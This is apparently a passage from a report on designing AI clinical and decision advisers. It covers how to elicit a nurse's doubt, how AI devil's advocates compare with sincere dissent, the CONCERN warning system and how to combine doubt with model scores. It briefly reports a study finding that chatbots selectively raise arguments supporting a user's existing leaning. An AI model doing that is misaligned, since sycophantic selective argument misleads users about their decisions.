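The last three forms in the table all push the nurse to give a reason. An old objection is that looking for reasons can distort a person's judgement. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't write down reasons. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people choose reasons that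 are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones behind their original reaction, and then change their opinion to match.

Their second experiment, on choosing college courses, suggests a risk in using checklists. Students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course made choices further from expert opinion than students who did not, apparently because the exercise made the courses seem more alike. A nurse who works through nine normal signs before reaching the abnormal one might likewise end up less worried than when she started.

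Taste in jam is very different from clinical judgment, and agreeing with experts is not the same as being right. But Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found a similar effect when answers could be checked against fact. Basketball fans who analysed their reasons were worse at predicting which teams would win. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that the effect depends on the task. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, which is largely intuitive, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon.

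Research on faces is closer to the nurse's problem, since a face is also easier to recognise than to describe. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that describing a robber's face made witnesses worse at picking him out of a line-up. In a 2014 replication by more than 20 laboratories, Alogna and colleagues found that describing the face shortly before the line-up lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. The drop was only 4 points when witnesses wrote the description straight after watching the crime and saw the line-up 20 minutes later.

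People who have no access to their real reasons may also invent some. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. On the ward, an invented reason could mislead the doctor. If the nurse feels obliged to write something and puts "pulse a bit up", the doctor may check the pulse, find it normal and go away reassured.

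None of these experiments involved nurses or AI advice, so the size of the risk on a ward is unknown. The remedy is cheap, however. The system can record how worried she is first, lock that answer, and only then invite a reason. Whatever the search for words does to her opinion, it can't change the rating that is already stored. The form might read:

1. "Compared with what his pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood results suggest, how does he seem to you?" (As expected, somewhat worse, much worse)
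2. "What have you noticed, or what might the system not know?" (A few signs to tick, a line for anything else, and "I can't say, but something is wrong")

The second question appears only if she answers "somewhat worse" or "much worse". The last option should trigger the same first response as the others, or nurses will soon learn to tick "colour" instead.

### When to accept a doubt without a reason

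Douw and colleagues describe emergency-team systems in which a nurse's worry is enough to justify a call, and others that combine worry with abnormal vital signs in a single score. They note that the combined score makes early calls harder, because the vital signs have to worsen as well. They also say it was unclear whether including worry improves patients' outcomes.

An adviser should accept a doubt without a reason when responding takes little effort and the operators have had the chance to learn the relevant patterns. The surgical nurse's doubt meets both conditions if the response is another set of observations. Demanding a reason would mostly suppress worries that the model has no other way to receive. The ward should also record the "I can't say" answers separately, since they may be more or less accurate than doubts that name a sign.

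Requiring a reason is easier to justify when operators have had little feedback on their hunches, or when the doubt alone would overturn the recommendation. An intelligence analyst who disagrees with a five-year forecast should have to name a fact or an assumption that a colleague can examine. A nurse who wants her patient moved to intensive care should have to do the same, but she can first call a doctor to the bedside without explaining her doubt, and they can look for the reason together.

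## Decide whether the system should argue against its own recommendation

Even a well-worded question leaves the nurse to think of the objection herself, so a designer could have the system supply one. Under the low-risk rating, the screen might show: "This rating could be wrong. Some patients deteriorate after bowel surgery while their observations are still normal." The designer hopes that seeing one objection will make the nurse more willing to voice her own.

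The two designs are easy to confuse because both invite disagreement, but they draw on different information. A question can bring out the wife's remark about the steroid tablets. An objection from the system can use only what the system already has, so it adds no private information. It has to work by changing what the nurse notices, thinks about or is willing to say. There are three main ideas about how it might do that:

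- The objection breaks unanimity. People find it hard to resist a view that everyone else seems to share. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments, which Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recount in *More Isn't Always Better*, people went along with a plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials when everyone around them gave it.
- The objection prompts a search for contrary evidence. A nurse who goes to check it may come across some other sign of trouble.
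- The objection makes disagreement socially safer. If the screen has already questioned the rating, the nurse is not the first to do so in front of a senior doctor.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against a position, regardless of what they believe. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to raise everything negative about candidates for sainthood, and dropped its traditional form in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens offered authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who believes what they are arguing.

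The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who describes this work in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), wanted to know whether assigned dissent works as well as authentic dissent. In her first experiment, participants discussed a personal injury case by computer in what seemed to be groups of four, but the researchers had scripted every message they received. All the participants initially favoured compensation below $150,000, on a scale that ran to over $525,000, and two of the supposed colleagues agreed. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants learned that the dissenter believed them, and others that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

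Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, as if to convince themselves they had been right. A nurse using an AI adviser who half trusts the green score might likewise read a routine objection, answer it in her head and trust the score more. But Nemeth's comparison is with authentic dissent, so the result doesn't establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent.

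Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether devil's advocates are less effective because nobody knows what they really think. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who typed from a script. In three versions, the dissenter was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, opposed to the script, or in line with it. In a fourth, the dissenter simply disagreed. Participants who faced the authentic dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who faced any of the devil's advocates. Even the devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument did no better than the other two. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

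A nurse deciding about one patient needs the right answer, not a longer list of ideas, so an experiment on how groups look for evidence is more relevant than one on solutions to a management problem. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) put 201 managers and employees into groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they preferred. Confidence explained an important part of the effect.

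Sincere dissent can also help when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a problem that they could solve only by pooling facts that different members held. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups that began with a disagreement solved it significantly more often, even if nobody's first preference was correct. The researchers attribute this mainly to more intense discussion. Similarly, what the nurse knows about the steroids matters only if something leads her to mention it. The study is good evidence that one person's objection can bring out what another person knows, but the objections in these groups were sincere.

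A devil's advocate may be more useful where some real disagreement already exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even put more into it. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation fell in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members had started with different preferences. One explanation is that the assigned critic made it easier for the sincere one to keep objecting. If so, a staged objection could help a nurse who already has a doubt but do little for one who has none.

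Other research is more favorable to the devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that the technique had improved group performance over "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches". An adviser that gives a single recommendation with no opposing argument seems similar to those approaches.

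These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because an assigned objection can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. On the ward, the system can get the sincere objection by asking the nurse. A staged objection makes more sense when operators have no private information and nobody is likely to disagree.

### The first AI devil's advocates

Two experiments from 2024 tested the idea with AI. Their systems are now so dated that the results are mainly of historical interest, but both experiments exposed problems that a better model would not automatically solve.

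In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw a prediction from a model called RiskComp, and then joined a group discussion. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of RiskComp's training data. On the cases in the experiment, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for these defendants and 62.5% of the time for the other defendants.

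In most groups, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo played devil's advocate in one of four styles. It argued against either RiskComp or the group's majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that kept replying and argued against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy compared with having no devil's advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is no more than about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case out of the eight each group judged. Because four styles were tested, a p-value so close to 5% is weak evidence.

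The improvement was also limited mostly to the kinds of defendants RiskComp was trained on, and none of the four styles significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong. The language model had RiskComp's predictions but no information about the gap in RiskComp's training data, so it could not show the group which predictions to doubt. Some groups tired of its repeated points and stopped listening. People who worked with the most successful version also rated their own performance lowest, and found their teammates' information less useful than people without a devil's advocate did.

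Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, compared three roles for an AI in a simple task. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people could do with about 80% accuracy unaided. The AI was 90% accurate for some participants and 65% for others. Everyone chose a category first and then received one of three kinds of help:

- A recommender gave the AI's answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
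- An analyser highlighted the evidence for and against every category, without recommending one.
- A devil's advocate highlighted evidence against the participant's choice and named an alternative, even when the AI agreed with the participant.

When the AI was 90% accurate, people who had the recommender were significantly more accurate than those with either alternative. When it was 65% accurate, people who had the analyser were the most accurate, but they were significantly better only than those with the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance on the weaker AI compared with the recommender, but it increased under-reliance on both AIs. Participants were also consistently reluctant to keep using it.

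This devil's advocate argued against the person's answer, whereas the one that worked best for Chiang and colleagues argued against the AI's. If the nurse has just recorded that the man seems "much worse" than his observations suggest, a system that always objects to her answer would argue against the doubt the ward wanted to collect.

### Experiments with newer systems

Current language models argue much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, but more persuasive objections can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that AI counterarguments could reverse people's judgments in moral dilemmas, more often when people had low confidence or found the dilemma difficult. A nurse with a vague worry has similarly low confidence. The dilemmas had no objectively correct answer, so the reversals can't count as improvements, and a designer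 should not treat the number of changed minds as a sign that objections work.

By default, chatbots tend to side too readily with the user. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. A designer who wants a system to present the case against its recommendation therefore has to build that in.

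Only one of these experiments compares the two designs directly. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems to their city. After a first attempt, some students reviewed their work without guidance. Others followed written steps for thinking through conflicts between residents, city staff and other groups. A third set used an AI agent that followed much the same steps but raised the objections itself, in a deliberately adversarial tone.

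Students reported more reconsideration and made more improvements with either the written steps or the agent than with unguided review. The agent raised more conflicting perspectives than the written steps, and students who used it generated and discarded more ideas. But students could get much of the reconsideration by following written prompts and finding the objections themselves. A website redesign has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show which approach would catch more errors.

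In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's objections make it safer for a junior person to disagree. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave them role-played business decisions, such as whom to promote. The instructions steered the junior towards a different choice from the seniors, who also decided whether the junior would get a bonus. Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI only posted its own counterarguments. In the rest, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about these messages.

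| Average rating by juniors, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalised, but no safer. The researchers had expected relaying the juniors' objections through the AI to protect them more, but it significantly lowered their ratings of both satisfaction and safety. The seniors tended to dismiss whatever the AI posted. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". When the AI relayed the juniors' objections, the juniors saw their own views dismissed too. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 juniors, but the risk is easy to recognise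 on a hospital ward. If a system turns a nurse's worry into one more automated warning, a doctor may dismiss a concern they would have taken seriously from the nurse.

In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an AI that recommends with one that challenges assumptions in complex managerial decisions. They predict that the challenger will improve decisions by making people think through more information, but that it will also require more mental effort. This is still a hypothesis, and the results from Ma and colleagues suggest that the outcome will depend on the AI's accuracy.

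### When several AIs really disagree

A system that consults several models can show disagreement without a script. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 people in Japan, who predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put the models' reasons into words. The AIs' advice sometimes conflicted because the underlying models differed.

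Three AIs led to better final answers than one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly more accurate than one on any task.

In the panels of three, people behaved very differently when one AI dissented. The percentages below are from cases where the participant's first answer conflicted with the panel's majority.

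| Task | Panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | Switched to a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Income | One dissenter | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending | One dissenter | 75% | 31% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 59% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 65% | 37% |

With a dissenter on the panel, people defended their correct answers far more often, which supports the idea that breaking unanimity frees them to disagree. But they also rejected much more correct advice. On the income task, they kept 39 points more of their correct answers and accepted 44 points less of the correct advice. If the dissent caused both changes, it would raise accuracy only where the majority was wrong in more than

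44 ÷ (44 + 39) = 53%

of its disagreements with the person. The same sum gives 41% for reoffending and 40% for dating. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used to simulate a second reader, the AI was wrong in about 38% of the cases where either it or the person was right and the other was wrong. Even there, a dissenting voice would have done slightly more harm than good at these rates, and with a stronger AI it would do worse.

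The calculation is rough because the researchers did not assign the splits at random. Models tend to disagree about difficult cases, where the majority is less reliable and people have good reason to keep their own view. People's final answers were more accurate than their first ones when a panel of three AIs split two to one or a panel of five split four to one. When a panel of five split three to two, accuracy did not improve on any task.

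### Whether a machine's dissent can be authentic

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without the discomfort that a human devil's advocate may feel. But a model told to object is like Nemeth's scripted accomplice, because it would have objected to the opposite recommendation too.

Whether a language model believes anything is a hard philosophical question, but a designer can ask a simpler one: does the objection depend on the case? Suppose the ward's system adds a counterargument to every low-risk rating. Like stray unease, the objection is then equally common among patients who will deteriorate and patients who will stay well, so it gives no sign of who is in danger. Now suppose that the ward runs a second model. Among 1,000 patients with low ratings, it disagrees with the rating for eight of the 20 who will deteriorate and 49 of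 the 980 who will stay well. Its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of

40% ÷ 5% = 8,

and raises the patient's risk from 2% to about 14%. These figures are invented, but a hospital could calculate real ones from its records. In this limited sense the second model's dissent is authentic, because it appears more often when something is wrong.

A machine's dissent may be informative and still influence people less than a person's would. Nemeth's participants responded partly to facing someone who had the conviction to disagree, and the seniors in the Korean experiment gave little weight to a machine's view. Making the machine seem more human is unlikely to fix this. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave their AIs faces, names and a conversational tone, neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. Presenting a scripted objection as the system's real assessment might get more attention at first,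 but it would be dishonest, and operators would probably discount later warnings once they found out.

Two models can also agree for bad reasons. If both learned from similar records, they will make many of the same errors, and neither can account for the steroids if nobody has entered them. A panel of models therefore cannot replace the nurse's answer.

### What to put on the screen

For the surgical ward, the system should ask the nurse for her view and leave out the scripted counterargument. She may already have a sincere objection, and she will soon stop noticing a generic warning that applies to everyone after bowel surgery. If the system does show objections, it should wait until she has recorded her rating. Otherwise a remark about the patient's blood pressure might draw her attention away from his colour.

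When a second model really disagrees, the screen can show the disagreement in a line or two, along with the facts behind it and how often such disagreements have proved right. The message might read: "A second model rates him high-risk because his white cell count has doubled since yesterday. When it has disagreed like this, about one patient in seven has deteriorated." Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views and laying out the models' reasons so that people can compare them easily. When many models split almost evenly, listing their opinions would mostly add confusion, so the system should just tell the nurse that the models can't settle the case.

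A single model can do something similar, without simulating disagreement, by listing the strongest evidence against its own rating, such as blood results that are 14 hours old. This resembles the analyser role, which worked best when the AI was less accurate than the people using it. If the adviser is much more accurate than its operators and they have no information that it lacks, the evidence from Ma and colleagues favours a plain recommendation.

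A full devil's advocate is easiest to justify for slow, high-stakes decisions on which everyone already agrees. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes investors who choose a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and must defend the memo under questioning. She calls this "a clone of authentic dissent". An intelligence unit could have a separate model draft such a memo from the same evidence before being given the main assessment. An analyst would then check the sources and defend the contrary case to colleagues. If an analyst already disagrees with the assessment, that analyst should write the memo instead.

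## Detect doubt from behaviour instead of asking

A worried nurse often acts before she tells anyone. The adviser may have scheduled her patient's next observations for four hours' time, but she might go back after 90 minutes to take his pulse, write a comment beside his oxygen reading and hold back his evening blood-pressure tablet. Each action leaves an entry in his electronic record, and a system that reads those entries could detect her unease without asking her.

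### How CONCERN turns nursing records into a colour

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is an early warning system that works this way. Whereas conventional early warning scores depend on the vital signs themselves, CONCERN mainly counts how often, and when, nurses record things. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, list the inputs to one version:

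- how often nurses measured each of five vital signs, and how often they added a comment to one
- how often they gave an as-needed medicine or withheld a scheduled one
- how many notes they wrote, and whether the notes mentioned any of 21 topics, such as chest pain, abnormal mental state or a general concern
- the hour, the day of the week, the month and how long the patient had been there

These actions can reflect worry because they go beyond what the hospital requires. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours on a unit where the policy is every six. Another nurse withholds metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60 when it is usually about 90. A rate of 60 is normal for most people, so a conventional score would probably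 not flag it.

Comments on oxygen readings are a particularly strong signal. Nurses told the researchers that they use these comments to tell doctors when they have to keep adjusting a patient's oxygen supply to hold the reading at a normal level. A doctor who looked only at the reading would see nothing wrong.

CONCERN also counts entries at common and uncommon hours separately. In CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, David Albers, one of the developers, says that measurements at certain times, such as a white blood cell count at 2 a.m., give a strong signal. Someone probably had a reason for ordering the test at that hour.

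The system then works in four steps:

1. Every hour, it collects the patient's records from the past 24 hours.
2. It applies models that the developers trained on past hospital stays, choosing those that suit the patient's circumstances, such as five hours into an intensive-care stay on a Friday night.
3. It estimates the risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours and converts this into green, yellow or red.
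4. It shows the colour beside the patient's name on the list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in.

There is no pop-up alarm. Staff can double-click the colour to see which factors produced it and up to three days of score history. The developers set the thresholds so that only 2% to 3% of patients would be red, according to the trial protocol (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*). For yellow, the protocol gives 20% to 25% in one place and 10% in another.

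In old records, a red CONCERN score was about as informative about events 48 hours later as a high score on either of two conventional systems was about events six hours later. The developers often describe this as detecting deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean doctors get 42 extra hours of warning about each patient. The events also included emergency-team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care, so CONCERN, like the triage nurses in Rome, may partly have been predicting what worried staff would do next.

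### The trial

Deaths are a much better test, and a trial measured them. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Medicine in 2025) randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States to display the colours or continue with usual care. It covered 60,893 hospital stays between October 2020 and October 2022, and left out patients in palliative care or with orders not to resuscitate.

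The table includes only the first serious event in each stay. A hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate in units with CONCERN.

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
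| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as about one fewer death for every 250 patients. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

The trial's researchers originally reported that stays were 11.2% shorter, but have since published a correction. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio as 0.96 (interval 0.93 to 0.99), so stays were about 4% shorter.

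Part of the reduction in deaths may also come from how deaths were counted. The four kinds of event and the patients discharged without any of them add up exactly to the number of stays, so a patient who went to intensive care and died there apparently counts as a transfer, not a death. The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths with CONCERN and roughly 100 more transfers. Some of the extra patients in intensive care will have died later, but most intensive-care patients survive, so the counting method probably explains only part of the difference.

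The two groups were not perfectly matched either. The usual-care group included 12 of the 21 intensive care units, and its patients had slightly more chronic illness. Adjusting for these and other differences hardly changed the result for deaths, but it cut the apparent reduction in sepsis from about 18% to 7.5%. The sepsis result is fragile because its confidence interval nearly reaches 1.

Patients also moved between units with and without the display. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so an earlier warning on another unit could have affected the outcome. They had planned to compare whole units over time, but analysed individual patients instead because so many moved. Staff knew whether they could see the colours, and the pandemic disrupted both hospital systems. A reduction of a third is very large for a coloured dot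 that nobody has to act on, and other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that figure.

### Nurses' concern or any earlier warning

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a similar coloured dot based on vital signs. It therefore cannot show whether patients benefited because the system used nurses' concern or because staff received an earlier warning of any kind. The training that came with the display, or having every doctor and nurse look at the same colour, could also have helped.

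Yin and colleagues pooled the randomised trials of other warning systems outside intensive care and found no clear reduction in deaths. For systems that use predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31. This gives some reason to think that CONCERN's advantage comes from more than just having a warning, but the interval is too wide to rule out that these systems reduce deaths as much as CONCERN does.

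An older trial suggests another explanation. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), a computer accurately identified high-risk patients. Of those with alerts, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the others. Yet notifying a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. That system gave nurses a computer's estimate, whereas CONCERN's colour shows doctors the nurse's own concern. Its developers point out that "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk". If that is why CONCERN worked, a nurse's direct answer to a question might work as well, provided doctors see it.

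A trial could separate these explanations by giving all units the same training, but some a dot based on vital signs and others a dot based on nurses' behaviour.

### What behaviour adds to ordinary clinical data

Designers need to know how much nurses' behaviour would add to an adviser that already has the vital signs. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* by trying to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead in 63,285 intensive-care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. The last column gives the F-measure, which combines the first two columns and is high only when both are high.

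| Information | Share of deteriorating patients detected | Share of alarms that were correct | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard vital-signs score | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| How often staff recorded observations | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

The frequency of observations, without any of the readings, did at least as well as the vital-signs score. Using both roughly doubled the share of alarms that were correct compared with vital signs alone, but still missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated.

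The comparison favours the nurses' records in two ways. The vital-signs score was a fixed points system, whereas Wan and colleagues fitted the other two models to the data, so some of the gain may come from the fitting. For patients who survived, the data came from the day or so before discharge, when nurses probably check them less often, which makes the contrast with dying patients easier to detect. A modern adviser would also use blood tests and much else, so the nurses' behaviour would add less.

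Staff also leave a trace in the messages they send. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the wording and frequency of 1.5 million pager messages at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They left out messages from the last three hours before an event, because staff might already have been reporting the emergency in them. For deterioration within 12 hours, the messages alone had an area under the curve of 0.724, compared with 0.773 for a widely used commercial score and 0.797 for the two combined.

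The commercial score is a better comparison than a simple vital-signs score, and the gain over it is smaller. The confidence intervals for the commercial score and the combined model overlap, and the combined model made predictions only when a new message arrived. In 53.8% of deteriorations, nobody had sent a new message in the previous six hours. A system that took a lack of messages as a sign that the patient was well would be wrong about many of these patients.

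### Response time and hesitation

A designer could also record how long the nurse takes to click "confirm", or whether she reopens the chart first. In laboratory tasks, people usually take longer over choices they are less confident about, so a long pause could be a sign of doubt.

On a ward, a 20-second pause could equally mean that a patient called out or that the computer was slow, and a busy nurse may click quickly despite her unease. Hesitation is therefore a much weaker basis for an alarm than repeated visits to the bedside, which take effort and are unlikely to be accidental.

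A hospital that wants to use response times should first compare each nurse's pauses with her usual speed on similar cases, then check whether unusually long pauses predict that the adviser was wrong. Until it has evidence that they do, it should not let a pause change a patient's risk estimate.

Departing from the adviser's recommendation is a better sign of doubt. If the system schedules observations in four hours and the nurse returns after 90 minutes, she has in effect disagreed with the schedule, even if she confirmed it.

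### How the signal can become distorted

Nurses may change what they record once they know their entries affect a score. A nurse who wants a doctor to come could take extra readings until the dot turns yellow. Another might hold back a comment to avoid a conversation about why her patient's dot is red. The CONCERN team anticipated such changes and planned to update the model every three months. After an interim analysis at the first site, they decided no update was necessary and kept the same version throughout. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can perform well on average while some nurses change how they chart, and habits could take longer than a year to shift.

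Some distortions are unintentional. If a yellow dot makes nurses check a patient more often, the system could treat the extra checks as signs of further worry and keep the dot yellow. An adviser that sets the observation schedule could likewise mistake checks it ordered for signs of the nurse's own doubt. The designer should count only checks beyond those that the system or the hospital's rules required.

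A heavy workload can hide a nurse's worry, because a nurse who is too busy to make an extra visit leaves no trace of it. In simulations with 17 nurses and six physicians, some participants also warned that staff often enter observations later in a batch, which would delay the signal. The protocol acknowledges that staff might overlook patients marked green, and on a short-staffed night a patient could be green because nobody had time to make the extra visits that would show concern.

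Staff can also mistake the colour for an independent second opinion when it partly reflects their own. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a team that suspects deterioration at 9:00 and orders a blood test. A model predicting at 9:05 can use the existence of that order, so its warning partly repeats the team's own suspicion. The screen should therefore show that the colour reflects staff behaviour.

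### Surveillance

Nurses write observations and notes for colleagues to read, so using those records to estimate a patient's risk is close to their original purpose. But a nurse doesn't mean to communicate anything by the timing of her clicks. Managers could also use the timing data to see who works slowly or charts late, and a nurse who suspects that they do has a good reason to change her behaviour.

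The CONCERN protocol included showing the scores to the clinical team and, on a unit dashboard, to nursing directors. Directors may need the scores to decide where to send staff, but information about patients can easily become information about nurses in this way. Some clinicians in the simulations liked that the system gave value to nurses' documentation, while others worried that it would lead staff to rely on computers and spend less time with patients. These were a few people trying a prototype, so a hospital can't tell from their reactions how its own nurses would feel about permanent monitoring.

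The hospital should tell nurses which entries the system uses, attach scores to patients instead of individual nurses, and promise not to use the data in performance reviews. If it won't make that last promise, it should ask nurses directly.

### Traces compared with questions

| | Direct question | Behavioural trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's time** | A few seconds for each answer | None |
| **Cost to build** | Low: a short form | High: many past records with known outcomes, plus regular checks |
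| **How a doubt gets lost** | The nurse answers "no concerns" by reflex | The nurse has no time to do or record anything extra |
| **What a colleague learns** | What she noticed, if she can name it | That staff are paying the patient unusual attention |
| **Control** | She chooses what to share | The system infers a doubt she may not have wanted to share |

Neither asking about doubts nor inferring them from behaviour is consistently more reliable. If a nurse tells the system that she has no concerns and then visits the patient three times before midnight, her behaviour is probably the better guide. But she may also visit often because he is lonely, or because his bed is next to the nurses' station. CONCERN can show a doctor that the nurse has been recording the patient's oxygen level unusually often, but the doctor still has to ask her to learn that the patient's wife mentioned the steroid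 tablets.

The effort of building such a system also limits where it makes sense. CONCERN's developers trained their model on data from 217,166 hospital stays, and few organisations have anything similar. A method based on traces also needs operators who have some freedom to act on their doubts and whose actions leave a record. An intelligence analyst who keeps reopening one source document might leave a usable trace, but the agency may wait years to learn whether the assessment was wrong. For most small teams, asking operators directly takes less effort and is more informative.

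A large hospital with detailed records can use both charting behaviour and direct questions to detect nurses' doubts. It should not treat a lack of extra charting as evidence that a nurse has no doubts. When her behaviour does suggest concern, someone should ask her what she has noticed.

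## Weigh the doubt against the model's estimate

Once the ward staff know that the nurse is worried, they have to make one decision based on both her worry and the score. There are four main ways to combine the two.

| Rule | On the ward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides alone | The nurse sees the score and sets the schedule as she thinks best | She has to weigh the two in her head |
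| The operator adjusts the score | She adds or removes points within set limits | She may add points for signs the score already counts |
| The algorithm takes the doubt as an input | The system calculates a new risk from its estimate and her answer | It needs a record of past answers and outcomes |
| A fixed rule applies | Any stated worry leads to another set of observations | It treats strong and weak worries alike |

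### Bayes' rule and double counting

The earlier ward example multiplied the odds by the likelihood ratio. This is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct combination if the inputs are right:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

If the model puts a patient's risk at 2% and a nurse's worry has a likelihood ratio of 5, the new odds are 5 to 49, a risk of about 9%. A ward that orders an extra check above 5% would order one because of her worry.

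But that calculation is right only if the ratio of 5 measures what her worry adds to the score. A ward that calculated the ratio from all its patients would probably get a figure that also reflects signs the model has already used. The table uses invented figures for 1,070 patients to show how this could happen.

| Patients | Worry about those who deteriorated | Worry about those who stayed well | Likelihood ratio |
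|---|---|---|---|
| Low score (2% risk) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 2 |
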